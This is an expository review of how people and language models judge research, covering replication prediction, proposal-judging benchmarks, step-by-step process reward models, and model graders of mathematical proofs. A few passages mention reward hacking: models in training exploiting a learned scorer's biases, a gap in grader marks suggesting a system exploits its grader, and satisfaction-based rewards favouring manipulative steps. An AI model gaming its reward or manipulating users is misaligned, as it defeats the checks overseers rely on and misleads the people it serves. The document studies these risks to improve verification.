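Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to predict whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time when they saw only a short description of each finding, and 67% of the time when they were also told how strong the original evidence was. So how plausible a claim sounds helps people predict whether it will replicate, and a plain statement about the statistics helps them further.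 But 27 findings is a small sample.

Computer models can also predict from a paper's text whether its findings will replicate. Yang, Youyou and Uzzi (2020), in *Estimating the Deep Replicability of Scientific Findings Using Human and Artificial Intelligence*, trained a model on papers that had passed or failed replication and tested it on others. Its predictions were right 65% to 78% of the time, depending on the test set. The model did better when trained on the papers' words than on their reported statistics. Its predictions seemed to depend on combinations of words rather than obvious sales talk such as "remarkable", and the researchers found no sign that it was just picking out certain topics or journals, so it is rather unclear what the model had learned. A reader could use its predictions to decide which papers to check first, but not to find out what is wrong with a particular paper.

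Structured discussion may do better still. In *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023) asked members of small groups to judge a claim separately, compare their reasons and then judge it again. They developed the method for SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that tried to rate the credibility of published claims. In a small validation study, the groups classified 84% of the claims correctly. Their question had a correct answer, and a member who noticed a tiny sample could tell the others. Grant panels have less information of this kind to share when they argue over how exciting a proposal is, which may explain the finding that discussion does not improve agreement between panels.

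### Predicting which work will prove valuable

Judging how much a piece of research will matter is harder still. Seven years after NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often its accepted papers had been cited. They compared the reviewers' scores with the logarithm of the citation counts, so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate. The correlation across 414 papers was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 rejected papers, and among those the scores did correlate with citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

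That conclusion is a little too strong. The accepted papers had already passed a cut based largely on the scores, so their scores covered a narrow range, which shrinks any correlation. If scores correlated with later citations at 0.2 across all submissions, we would expect a correlation of only about 0.1 among the top 23%. An observed 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, doesn't rule that out. So the scores could have had modest predictive value across all submissions, but an editor would still learn almost nothing from the difference between a high score and a very high one.

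Citation counts are also a crude measure of value. They don't directly show whether a paper is correct, and a popular topic or a well-known author can raise them.

Funders face the same problem, and can rarely see what a rejected project would have produced. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* quotes a review of the evidence that calls peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance". *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* states its finding in its title. Productivity can be measured only for funded grants, and their narrow range of scores will again make reviewers look worse than they are.

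### Language models as judges of research proposals

AI companies would like models to choose research directions as well as carry out the work, which requires a way to judge those directions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choice on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

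Much depends on how Baig and colleagues chose the 92 pairs. Another Claude model, Opus 4.6, wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 prompts about safety problems. Four researchers from a pool of ten rated the proposals for each prompt from 1 to 5, then discussed them in pairs and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept a comparison only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and had scored them at least two points apart, and they treated that researcher's preference as the right answer. To estimate human performance, they compared these answers with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion.

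Without this filtering, the experts would have looked no better than most of the models. Their preferences agreed with those of other researchers 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after. Discussion seemed to help only when the researcher ended up strongly confident, in which case agreement was 68%. Requiring the two-point gap raised agreement further. So the 77% describes experts on clear cases, not how well two researchers usually agree about a proposal.

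Even a perfect judge wouldn't score 100%, because the answers themselves contain mistakes. Suppose that each pair really does have a better proposal, and that every expert picks it with the same probability $a$, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.77$$

which gives an $a$ of about 0.87. On this assumption, a perfect judge would match the answers 87% of the time, and a model that matches 60% is picking the better proposal about 64% of the time. The gap between models and experts is then wider than it first appears, at 64% against 87%. If the experts share a mistaken preference, though, the calculation gives them too much credit.

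Transcripts of the discussions show why researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. More careful reading or a literature search would fix these disagreements. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, and someone would have to run the research to settle those. Even running the research might not settle the 21% that came from different views about how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility.

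Some of the models' mistakes were of a different kind. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the prompt closely, even though they were instructed not to. Removing the prompt improved their accuracy by 17 points on pairs written for the same prompt, but there were only 18 such pairs. More thinking helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest.

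All of these figures are rough, because the 92 pairs were built from only 50 proposals. Fable 5 scored only narrowly above chance, and no other model scored clearly above chance. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion. This is a fair criticism of the test as a measure of how well the researchers or the models could judge at their best.

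A low score also doesn't prove a model's judgment is bad. Baig and colleagues used experts' preferences as the right answers, rather than the results of carrying out the proposals, so a model may sometimes be right where the experts are wrong.

Access to information seems to affect how well models judge research. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) had ten models judge 300 papers from six disciplines. Structured information from tools raised the scores of four models, including Fable 5, from roughly 20–33 to 47–52. Some of what looks like poor taste may therefore be a lack of facts that aren't in the paper.

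Models can already write research proposals that look good. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared the proposals they wrote with papers that researchers published in 2026. Experts rated both without knowing which was which. The models' proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The comparison favours the humans somewhat, because it includes only human ideas that became papers. Expected success is also a reviewer's prediction, which may be wrong. But if presentation improves faster than the ideas do, reviewers will have to stop treating a well-written proposal as a sign of a careful researcher.

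## Checking reasoning one step at a time

A reader can check each line of a mathematical solution against the lines before it, whereas reviewers comparing research proposals can rarely point to one sentence that settles which is better. A model trained to score solutions line by line picked out right answers more often than one trained only on final answers. Scoring each step can also expose right answers reached through mistakes. But people disagree about which steps are mistakes even in school mathematics, and parts of the method have no obvious equivalent where nobody can be certain whether a step is correct.

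### When a good argument is enough

On some questions, one person with the right answer can convince everyone else. Levine and Smith (2013), in *Group Cognition*, list the conditions that the psychologists Laughlin and Ellis gave for this in 1986:

- The group agrees on a system, such as algebra, for finding the answer.
- The group has enough information to deduce the answer within that system.
- At least one member knows the answer and is willing and able to show why it is right.
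- The other members can recognise a right answer when they see it.

Few tasks fully meet these conditions, so psychologists treat "demonstrability" as a matter of degree. On algebra problems, a group usually adopts the right answer if one member has it, a pattern known as "truth wins". On vocabulary questions and analogies, it takes two members. Juries can't prove a verdict, and they tend to go with the larger faction.

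*Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) tested whether people recognise a good argument when they read one. In its puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that they can't tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

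Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer to a puzzle, 65 switched after reading one short argument for the right one, and 62 of them could then explain it correctly. None of the 19 people who had solved the puzzle switched after reading an argument for the wrong answer. The arguments came from other participants and didn't indicate how sure the writer was. Being more confident in the wrong answer didn't make people less likely to switch, as 42% of the more confident half did, compared with 36% of the less confident half.

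The wording alone can't explain this. In a control experiment, Trouche and colleagues showed people the same arguments but asked whether a married person was looking at another *married* person, which really can't be determined. The argument for "yes" persuaded only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly.

Still, 61% of the people with the wrong answer kept it after reading what amounts to a two-line proof. The 19 who resisted the bad argument had already solved the puzzle, while people reading a rationale often haven't solved the problem themselves.

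Demonstrability also depends on who is reading. Trouche and colleagues gave arithmetic problems to groups of ten-year-olds. On two of the problems, groups that included a child with the right answer adopted it 14 times out of 15. On another, about a stamp collector's purchases and sales, they did so only 8 times out of 13, and often adopted a confident child's wrong answer instead.

To convince a group, someone who knows the answer must also be able to argue for it. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found that a counterintuitive right answer spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

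Groups can get even a purely logical question wrong when the conclusion sounds right. In *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, Massolo and Traversi (2025) asked Argentine students whether the conclusions of short arguments followed from their premises. On invalid arguments with believable conclusions, individuals were right 51% of the time and groups 44%, a difference that could be due to chance. Groups did better than individuals on valid arguments. Massolo and Traversi conclude that "truth wins", meaning that one correct member is enough for the group to answer correctly, describes the groups best when the arguments are about facts, and that majority rule describes them best when the arguments are about abortion. The first conclusion seems too strong, because a lone member with the right answer prevailed in only 27% of cases.

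Forecasts mostly don't meet the requirement for enough information. The forecaster who noted that North Korea had last launched a missile of the relevant kind in 2017 made a claim anyone can check. But readers have no rule for deriving a probability of 5% rather than 15% from that date. They may find a mistake in a forecasting rationale, but finding none doesn't prove the forecast right.

### From step labels to a score

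Process supervision trains a model to judge reasoning by its steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, describe the version that OpenAI used for competition mathematics:

1. A language model writes solutions with each step on a new line.
2. People label each step positive if it is correct and makes progress, neutral if it is correct but makes none, and negative otherwise. They mostly stop at the first negative step.
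3. The researchers train a second model, the process reward model, to predict the label at the end of each step.
4. They combine the predictions into one score for the whole solution.
5. For a new problem, the first model writes many candidate solutions, and the researchers keep the one with the highest score.

Outcome supervision does not use step labels. An outcome reward model learns only from whether each solution's final answer is right, which a program can usually check without human help.

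There are two common ways to combine the step scores. If $p_i$ is the predicted probability that step $i$ is correct, the score of a solution with $n$ steps is either the product or the minimum:

$$S_{\text{product}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n \qquad\qquad S_{\text{min}} = \min(p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n)$$

The product is the probability that the whole solution is correct, provided that each $p_i$ is the chance that a step is right given that the earlier steps are. It tends to fall as a solution gets longer. Twenty steps at 0.98 give 0.67, while five steps at 0.95 give 0.77. The minimum ranks these two solutions the other way round, because it depends only on the weakest step. Lightman and colleagues got their best results with the product, counting neutral steps as correct. (This rule gives a writer no reason to pad, unlike the marks that human readers gave to forecasting tips.)

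Suppose the problem is to add 16/64 and 1/4, and a model writes three solutions. Solution A divides the top and bottom of 16/64 by 16 to get 1/4, then adds 1/4 to get 1/2. Solution B cancels the two 6s in 16/64, which also happens to leave 1/4, and then adds correctly. Solution C reduces the fraction properly but adds 1/4 and 1/4 to get 2/8, or 1/4. A good process reward model might score them like this (the step scores are invented):

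| | Final answer | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Label from the final answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solution A | 1/2 | 0.98, 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | Right |
| Solution B | 1/2 | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Right |
| Solution C | 1/4 | 0.98, 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | Wrong |

Outcome supervision treats B as just as good as A, and it is for someone who only wants this one answer. But a student or model that learns to cancel digits will turn 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3.

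### Right answers with wrong steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of the two methods on a language task. They used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often solutions with right answers contained at least one wrong step.

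Some of the models learned by imitating worked solutions that people had written, which is a form of process supervision. Others were given only five worked examples, then trained on their own solutions that reached the right answer. Every system generated 96 solutions per problem and chose one, either by majority vote on the final answer or with a reward model.

| How the model learned | How the solution was chosen | Wrong final answer | Wrong step behind a right answer |
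| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| From worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| From right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| From worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| From worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Models trained only on final answers got nearly as many answers right as models trained on worked solutions, but made many more mistakes in the reasoning that led to those right answers. Checking only final answers would have shown little difference between the models.

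People also find it hard to agree on whether a solution with a right answer contains a mistake. Two people checked each solution. For the model in the first row, at least one of them found a wrong step in 31.7% of the right-answer solutions, but both did in only 7.9%. This gives a kappa of roughly 0.25, about the same as for readers who rated forecasting tips. Each percentage in the last column is the average of the two checkers' results on 200 solutions, so the difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is about two solutions.

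An example from Uesato and colleagues suggests why checkers might disagree. The problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day. The model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and answered 12. The sentence is nonsense, but the multiplication is right. A strict checker would mark the step wrong, while a lenient one might treat the sentence as a wording mistake.

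The outcome reward model was trained on final-answer labels, but its scores agreed with human step labels more often (85% of the time) than with the final-answer labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising correct steps is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

Reward models also helped decide when not to trust an answer. When the system in the last row of the table declined to answer the 30% of problems where its chosen solutions scored lowest, its error rate fell from 14.1% on all problems to 2.7% on the rest.

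### A larger test

Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to harder problems from the MATH collection. They mostly showed labellers solutions that their current model rated highly but that reached a wrong answer, because each of these had to contain a mistake the model had missed.

With GPT-4 as the base model, their process reward model chose a right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat both the outcome reward model and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of candidate solutions. Lightman and colleagues then tried all three methods on recent exams that GPT-4 couldn't have seen in training, with 100 candidates per problem:

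| | Problems | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The process reward model got about 21 more problems right than the outcome reward model. On all three AP exams, the outcome reward model did worse than taking the most common answer. It did better only on the AMC contests, where the most common answer was usually wrong.

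The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so this wasn't a clean comparison. In a smaller experiment, Lightman and colleagues trained both kinds on the same solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Process supervision again worked better, at every amount of data they tried. Outcome supervision improved when the large model, rather than a final-answer check, labelled whole solutions right or wrong, probably because the large model rejected some solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

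Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage to the extra information in a step label. Most attempts at a hard problem contain a mistake, so learning that another one failed is of little use compared with learning where it failed. This may also explain why Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final answers. They trained their process reward model on far fewer solutions than their outcome reward model, and in Lightman and colleagues' small experiment, a small amount of process supervision did about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

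However, they tested their reward models only by checking whether the chosen solution had the right final answer. Their results are good evidence that step scores help to find correct answers, but they don't show how many of the chosen solutions were sound at every step.

### What automatic labels measure

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers looked for ways to do without them. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) names Math-Shepherd among several methods that use Monte Carlo estimation, which means estimating a probability by repeated sampling. To label a step, the researcher keeps the solution up to that point, has a model finish it many times, and counts how often the finished solutions reach the known right answer:

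$$c_i = \frac{\text{completions after step } i \text{ that reach the right answer}}{\text{all completions after step } i}$$

Human labels for a reasoning step are usually 0 or 1. In MiPS, a method from *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024), the label is the percentage of sampled completions from that step that reach the correct answer.

The percentage measures a particular model's chance of still reaching the right answer, not whether the step is correct. In the example above, a model that continues after the two 6s are removed only has to add 1/4 and 1/4, so the bad step would get a label near 100%. A capable model may also notice an earlier mistake and repair it, which raises the label of the mistaken step. A correct step gets a lower label when it begins an approach that the model can't finish.

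The labels are also noisy. If the true chance is 50% and the researcher samples eight completions, the estimate has a standard error of about 18 percentage points.

So a process reward model trained on these labels is closer to outcome supervision than its name suggests. Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model also scored every step, estimating the probability of reaching the right answer. Automatic labelling estimates the same probability with more samples per step. It can still find where most solutions go wrong, because mistakes in mathematics usually lower the chance of success. It is least reliable for solutions that reach the right answer despite containing wrong steps, which is where people most need a check on the reasoning.

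Choosing right answers is an incomplete test of a step scorer. *SAPO* (2026) makes this argument and also tests whether scorers can identify wrong steps. But GPT-4o labelled the steps in those tests, so a scorer that shares GPT-4o's mistakes would look better than it is.

ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark, is a more direct test. A checker must identify the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The main score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on sound ones, so a checker can't do well by approving everything. A checker with 90% accuracy on sound solutions but 30% on flawed ones scores 45%.

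*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) summarises results showing that the process reward models of the time mostly failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. General language models that were simply prompted to criticise each step did better. The reward models had apparently learned to recognise mistakes in familiar kinds of problems, and much of that skill did not transfer.

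### Why developers often reward only the answer

Lightman and colleagues used their reward models to choose among finished solutions. Developers can also use a reward model in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to write solutions that earn higher rewards. Many developers now assign these rewards with a program that checks only the final answer.

*VeriGate* (2026) gives the main reason for rewarding final answers rather than individual steps. If the answer checker is trustworthy, a model can't easily get the reward without getting the answer right. But a process reward model is itself trained and has biases that the model in training can learn to exploit. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that step rewards are harder to collect, though they give more frequent feedback than a single reward at the end.

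A scorer's exploitable mistakes matter more the harder its scores are optimized. Suppose one solution in 500 is flawed but gets a near-perfect score. A sample of 10 candidates has a 2% chance of including such a solution, and a sample of 1,000 has an 86% chance. Lightman and colleagues' model still did well when choosing among up to 1,860 candidates, so its bad mistakes must have been rare on those problems. In reinforcement learning, though, a flawed solution that scores well earns a reward, so solutions like it become more common.

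Some attempts to reward steps have not worked. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried splitting the reasoning in several ways, with step rewards taken from a language model's judgments, from rules that checked intermediate values, and from measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these approaches helped at any of three model sizes or on either of two datasets. The signals that looked plausible for linear algebra were very different from those for logical inference, so the paper found none that worked for both.

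Rewarding only the answer can leave errors in the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues measured this in systems that used an outcome reward model to choose the final solution. In the system rewarded only for right answers, 12.4% of the right answers came from reasoning with a wrong step. The figure fell to 5.5% when they also used an outcome reward model during training. Even an imperfect judge of steps can therefore improve the reasoning, at least when training is as brief as theirs was. VeriGate aims to add step rewards while keeping the reliability of the answer check.

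### Checkers that explain their verdicts

The process reward models described so far score each step without giving a reason. Newer checkers often write an analysis before giving a verdict, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls them generative verifiers. *ScalePRM* (2025) compares three formats: a single yes or no for the answer, a verdict on each step, and a written rationale before each verdict.

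Such a checker can be simple. *PRISM* (2026) prompts an ordinary language model to write a note of at most twelve words on each step and then score the step +1, 0 or -1. A score of 0 means the step is correct but trivial. A wrong step gets -1, and so does any later step that depends on it, so in the fraction example, the first two steps of solution B would both get -1.

Writing an analysis lets the model redo a calculation instead of judging it by its appearance, and gives a person something to check. But the analysis is another rationale, and it may be wrong or have little to do with how the model reached its verdict.

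Formal tools can settle some steps without relying on a model's judgment. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds the premises of each step and uses Z3, a program for automated logic, to test whether the step follows from them. The system looks up factual claims on the web. It applies neither test to steps with nothing to check, such as "This seems reasonable".

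The system still depends on language models to identify the premises and translate each sentence into logic. A mistranslated step can pass or fail for the wrong reason. The factual check also flags a claim as an error when web sources conflict or are missing, so a person has to decide which flagged claims are actually wrong.

People seem to need help with long reasoning. Before building the system, Chen and colleagues asked nine experienced users to find the errors in a model's chain of thought. Several found it too long and repetitive, and four said they couldn't trace its conclusions back to the premises. Step-by-step checking is easy to describe for a ten-line solution, but a current model may write more than a hundred steps, some of which revise or abandon earlier ones.

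*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a stricter approach. The model builds its solution from program components, and software checks that each component is used as its definition allows. This avoids a learned judge, but it works only for tasks that developers can express in such components. It also doesn't establish whether the components are the right ones for the problem.

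### Valid steps that look unusual

A step scorer may learn what good solutions usually look like instead of what makes a step valid. One test is to give it valid steps that few textbooks would include. To solve 2x + 6 = x + 9, for example, most people would subtract x from both sides. Adding 5 to both sides first is pointless but valid, so a sound checker should accept it.

*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports a test of this kind using linear equations, where the researchers knew exactly which steps were valid. Language models that did well on standard solutions often failed on valid non-standard ones, especially when they had to locate the first wrong step. Further training reduced the problem, but the amount varied by model.

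Taking a majority vote over repeated checks sometimes made the results worse. This is what we would expect if a model's mistakes are systematic, because voting makes the verdict more consistent without correcting the bias. For example, if a checker wrongly rejects a certain valid step 60% of the time, the majority verdict from 15 runs will reject it about 79% of the time.

These results show that some checkers respond to familiarity as well as logic. We don't know how far this extends beyond linear equations, and the test is better evidence about false alarms than about the opposite error, accepting a wrong step written in familiar and confident language. Trouche and colleagues' control experiment would be a good model for testing that error. They kept an argument's wording but changed the puzzle so that the argument no longer held, and nearly everyone who had the right answer rejected it.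 The same design would be easy to run on step scorers, with hundreds of problems instead of one.

### Arguments without a checkable answer

Locating errors carries over best to other kinds of reasoning. A forecasting rationale or a research proposal contains dates, sums, citations and inferences that a reader can check one by one. Journal reviewers missed most of the errors that editors planted in manuscripts, so a checker that went through every claim might well find more. But many important steps in these documents are judgments about what matters or what is likely. If checkers often disagree about school mathematics, they will probably disagree more about these judgments.

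The scoring rules carry over less well to forecasting. Multiplying step scores makes sense when a conclusion needs every step, as in a proof, but forecasters often give several separate reasons for the same conclusion. Suppose a forecaster gives three independent reasons, each with a 0.6 chance of being sound and each enough by itself if it is. The chance that at least one is sound is 0.94, but the product of the scores is 0.22. A scorer that used the product would penalise the forecaster for offering more support.

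Automatic labels have a deeper problem with forecasts, because each event has only one outcome. To apply Math-Shepherd's method to the sentence about Kim feeling ignored, a researcher would have a model complete the rationale many times and see how often the resulting forecast was right. Because the sentence pushes forecasts towards "yes", it would get a high label if North Korea launched a missile and a low one if it didn't, however many completions the model wrote. The researcher would need many different questions on which forecasters had reasoned in the same way, which is the kind of data the tournament studies used.

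*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that when a model takes a series of actions, such as browsing websites or using software, it often isn't clear whether a single action was correct, so developers estimate its value from the eventual outcome. They can usually repeat such a task, unlike a forecast, but the estimate still measures success rather than whether the action was sound.

Uesato and colleagues expected outcome rewards to improve reasoning less outside mathematics. In a math word problem, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers discourages most mistakes. But if the reward depends on a user's satisfaction, a manipulative step may increase the reward.

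## Model graders of whole proofs and arguments

A step scorer marks a solution line by line, but readers often want one verdict on the whole argument. The best language models of 2025 agreed with human markers on right-or-wrong verdicts about as often as two human markers agree with each other. Models do worse when they award partial credit, and usually worse still in blind grading, when they have only the problem and the proof. They pass some flawed proofs and fail some sound ones, and the balance between these mistakes varies a lot from model to model. A formal proof checker can settle whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem it checked is the one people meant.

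### Forty-eight solutions with planted errors

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). For each altered version they picked a target mark from 0 to 7 at random, then added errors that would lower the solution to that mark under the marking scheme. Logical gaps were the most common error, followed by misapplied theorems. Two people independently marked the resulting 48 solutions. Their agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements most, was 0.76, and their marks were within one point of each other 85% of the time.

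The study reports results for 20 model graders, which come from 16 models because four ran both with and without extended reasoning. The models are Claude Sonnet 4.6; DeepSeek-V3.2, V4-Flash and V4-Pro; Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro; GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini; Kimi K2.5; three Qwen models; and two versions of Prometheus, a model built for evaluating text. No grader reached the human kappa. The table gives kappas for a selection, using the average of 16 gradings per solution. Where a model ran in both modes, the figures are for extended reasoning.

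| | With reference solution and marking scheme | Blind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.03 |

With only 48 solutions, the gap between 0.69 and 0.76 could easily be chance. The ordinary correlations are further apart, at 0.89 between the two people and 0.72 between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the human marks, so the people were probably better. They may also have had an advantage, because the research team built the dataset and its markers may have known what sort of errors to expect.

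The human kappa is best compared with the left-hand column. The marks follow a detailed scheme, so a blind grader has to find each gap and also guess how many points to deduct for it. Some of the drop from 0.69 to 0.53, the best blind result, therefore comes from not knowing the scheme, and people would presumably do worse without it too.

These models are no longer the newest. None belongs to the Claude 5.5 or GPT-6 generations, which other researchers have tested on other proofs.

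### What a reference solution changes

Most of the stronger models marked better with the reference solution and marking scheme, but several others did better without them. Ospanov and colleagues found that small models often couldn't follow the reference solution, and that the scheme led them to award most of the points on every line. GPT-4o's marks were about three points too high out of seven. GPT-5's were about one point too high with the scheme and 0.6 points too low without it.

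A more elaborate procedure improved some models' grading. The researchers had a model argue for each possible mark from 0 to 7, then judge how fair each argument was, making more attempts for the marks that seemed promising. Compared with a majority vote over 16 gradings, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 0.30 to 0.57. DeepSeek-V4-Flash barely improved. The procedure needs a reference solution, so it can't grade a proof of a new theorem.

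*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger blind test, IMO-GradingBench. It contains 1,000 solutions that Google DeepMind's models wrote while the company prepared for the International Mathematical Olympiad, with marks from human experts. The errors arose naturally as the models tried to solve the problems. A grader had to sort each solution into one of four classes of roughly equal size, from correct to incorrect. OpenAI's o3 did best, classifying 54% of the solutions correctly, compared with about 25% for guessing.

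The same paper reports correlations of 0.93 and 0.96 with human experts for a grader built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had reference solutions and marking guidelines. But these correlations compare 14 models' average marks over 30 problems, and averaging removes much of the error in individual marks. They therefore support using the grader to rank models, but not relying on it to mark a single proof. On 170 of DeepMind's internal systems, the correlation was 0.87. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) notes that the grader can be less accurate on AI-written proofs, and suggests treating a gap between its marks and human marks as a possible sign that a system has learned to exploit it.

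Reference solutions can also cause false alarms. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), experts checked 29 errors that a Claude Opus model had flagged in AI-written proofs, and confirmed 26. In the other three, the model had compared the proof with a longer one by Heath and flagged a missing case that the problem didn't require.

Something similar happened with real students. Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, had teaching assistants and o3-mini mark 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. Graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed on the quality of the solution 87% of the time, but o3-mini agreed with them only 67% and 63% of the time. On the last part the assistants agreed 93% of the time, and o3-mini agreed with each group 33% of the time. It often found real mistakes but punished them too severely. It also took marks off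 for skipped steps that the course allowed, and sometimes for approaches unlike the instructor's. (When the assistants disagreed with each other, it was often because one of them had missed an error.)

### Missed errors and false alarms

A single accuracy figure may not show which mistakes a grader makes. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) collected human right-or-wrong verdicts on model-written proofs, more than 5,000 according to *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025). GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of 292 test proofs, but only 36% of those proofs were correct, so a grader that rejected all of them would have scored 64%. The human figure was 90.4%, measured on a different set of proofs that two people had marked.

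*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) measures separately how often model graders pass proofs that experts fail and how often they fail proofs that experts pass. Five models wrote proofs for 272 university-level problems, and 48 experts marked more than 1,300 of these proofs, passing 67.7%. Seven models then marked the proofs using a rubric for each problem. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro, had also written some of the proofs. Of the proofs the experts failed, GPT-5.2 Pro, the closest to the experts overall, passed 38%, DeepSeek-V3 passed 40% and Llama 4 Maverick passed 75%. DeepSeek-V3 also failed 12% of the proofs the experts passed.

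The damage from missed errors depends on how many proofs are flawed. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1% of all the proofs. About 12% of all proofs were flawed ones that it passed (0.38 × 32.3%), so the experts would have failed roughly one in six of the proofs it passed. On harder problems, where more attempts fail, that share would rise even if the grader were just as good at spotting errors.

Newer models may miss fewer flawed proofs. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna judge proofs that the public had submitted for research-level problems in number theory. Experts had graded each proof as correct, partial, or containing major issues. The models agreed with the experts 66% of the time (kappa 0.50). In 7.1% of all verdicts, a model called a proof correct when the experts had not. No grade applied to more than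 39.4% of the proofs, so at least 60% were not fully correct, and the models passed at most about 12% of those. This compares well with 38%, but the proofs and grading scales were different. The experts also used AI summaries in reaching their verdicts, so their grades weren't fully independent of AI.

Stricter graders usually approve fewer flawed proofs but judge others too harshly. Sorani and colleagues built a process that summarises a proof and its supporting code separately, then looks for conflicts between the summaries. It cut wrongly approved proofs from 7.1% to 4.9% of verdicts. But the graders became harsher on other proofs, and their overall agreement with the experts fell slightly, to 63%.

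Repeated checks have similar limits. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), a model named Luna checked each proof eight times, and people reviewed 600 of the results. When all eight checks found no error, people still found a substantive one in 7.5% of the proofs. When seven of the eight found none, people accepted 68% of the proofs, so requiring all eight to pass rejects many good proofs. The paper's figures imply that about 7% of the proofs people rejected had passed all eight checks. If each check had an independent 50% chance of missing an error, only 0.4% would have passed. The model must therefore miss some errors on nearly every check.

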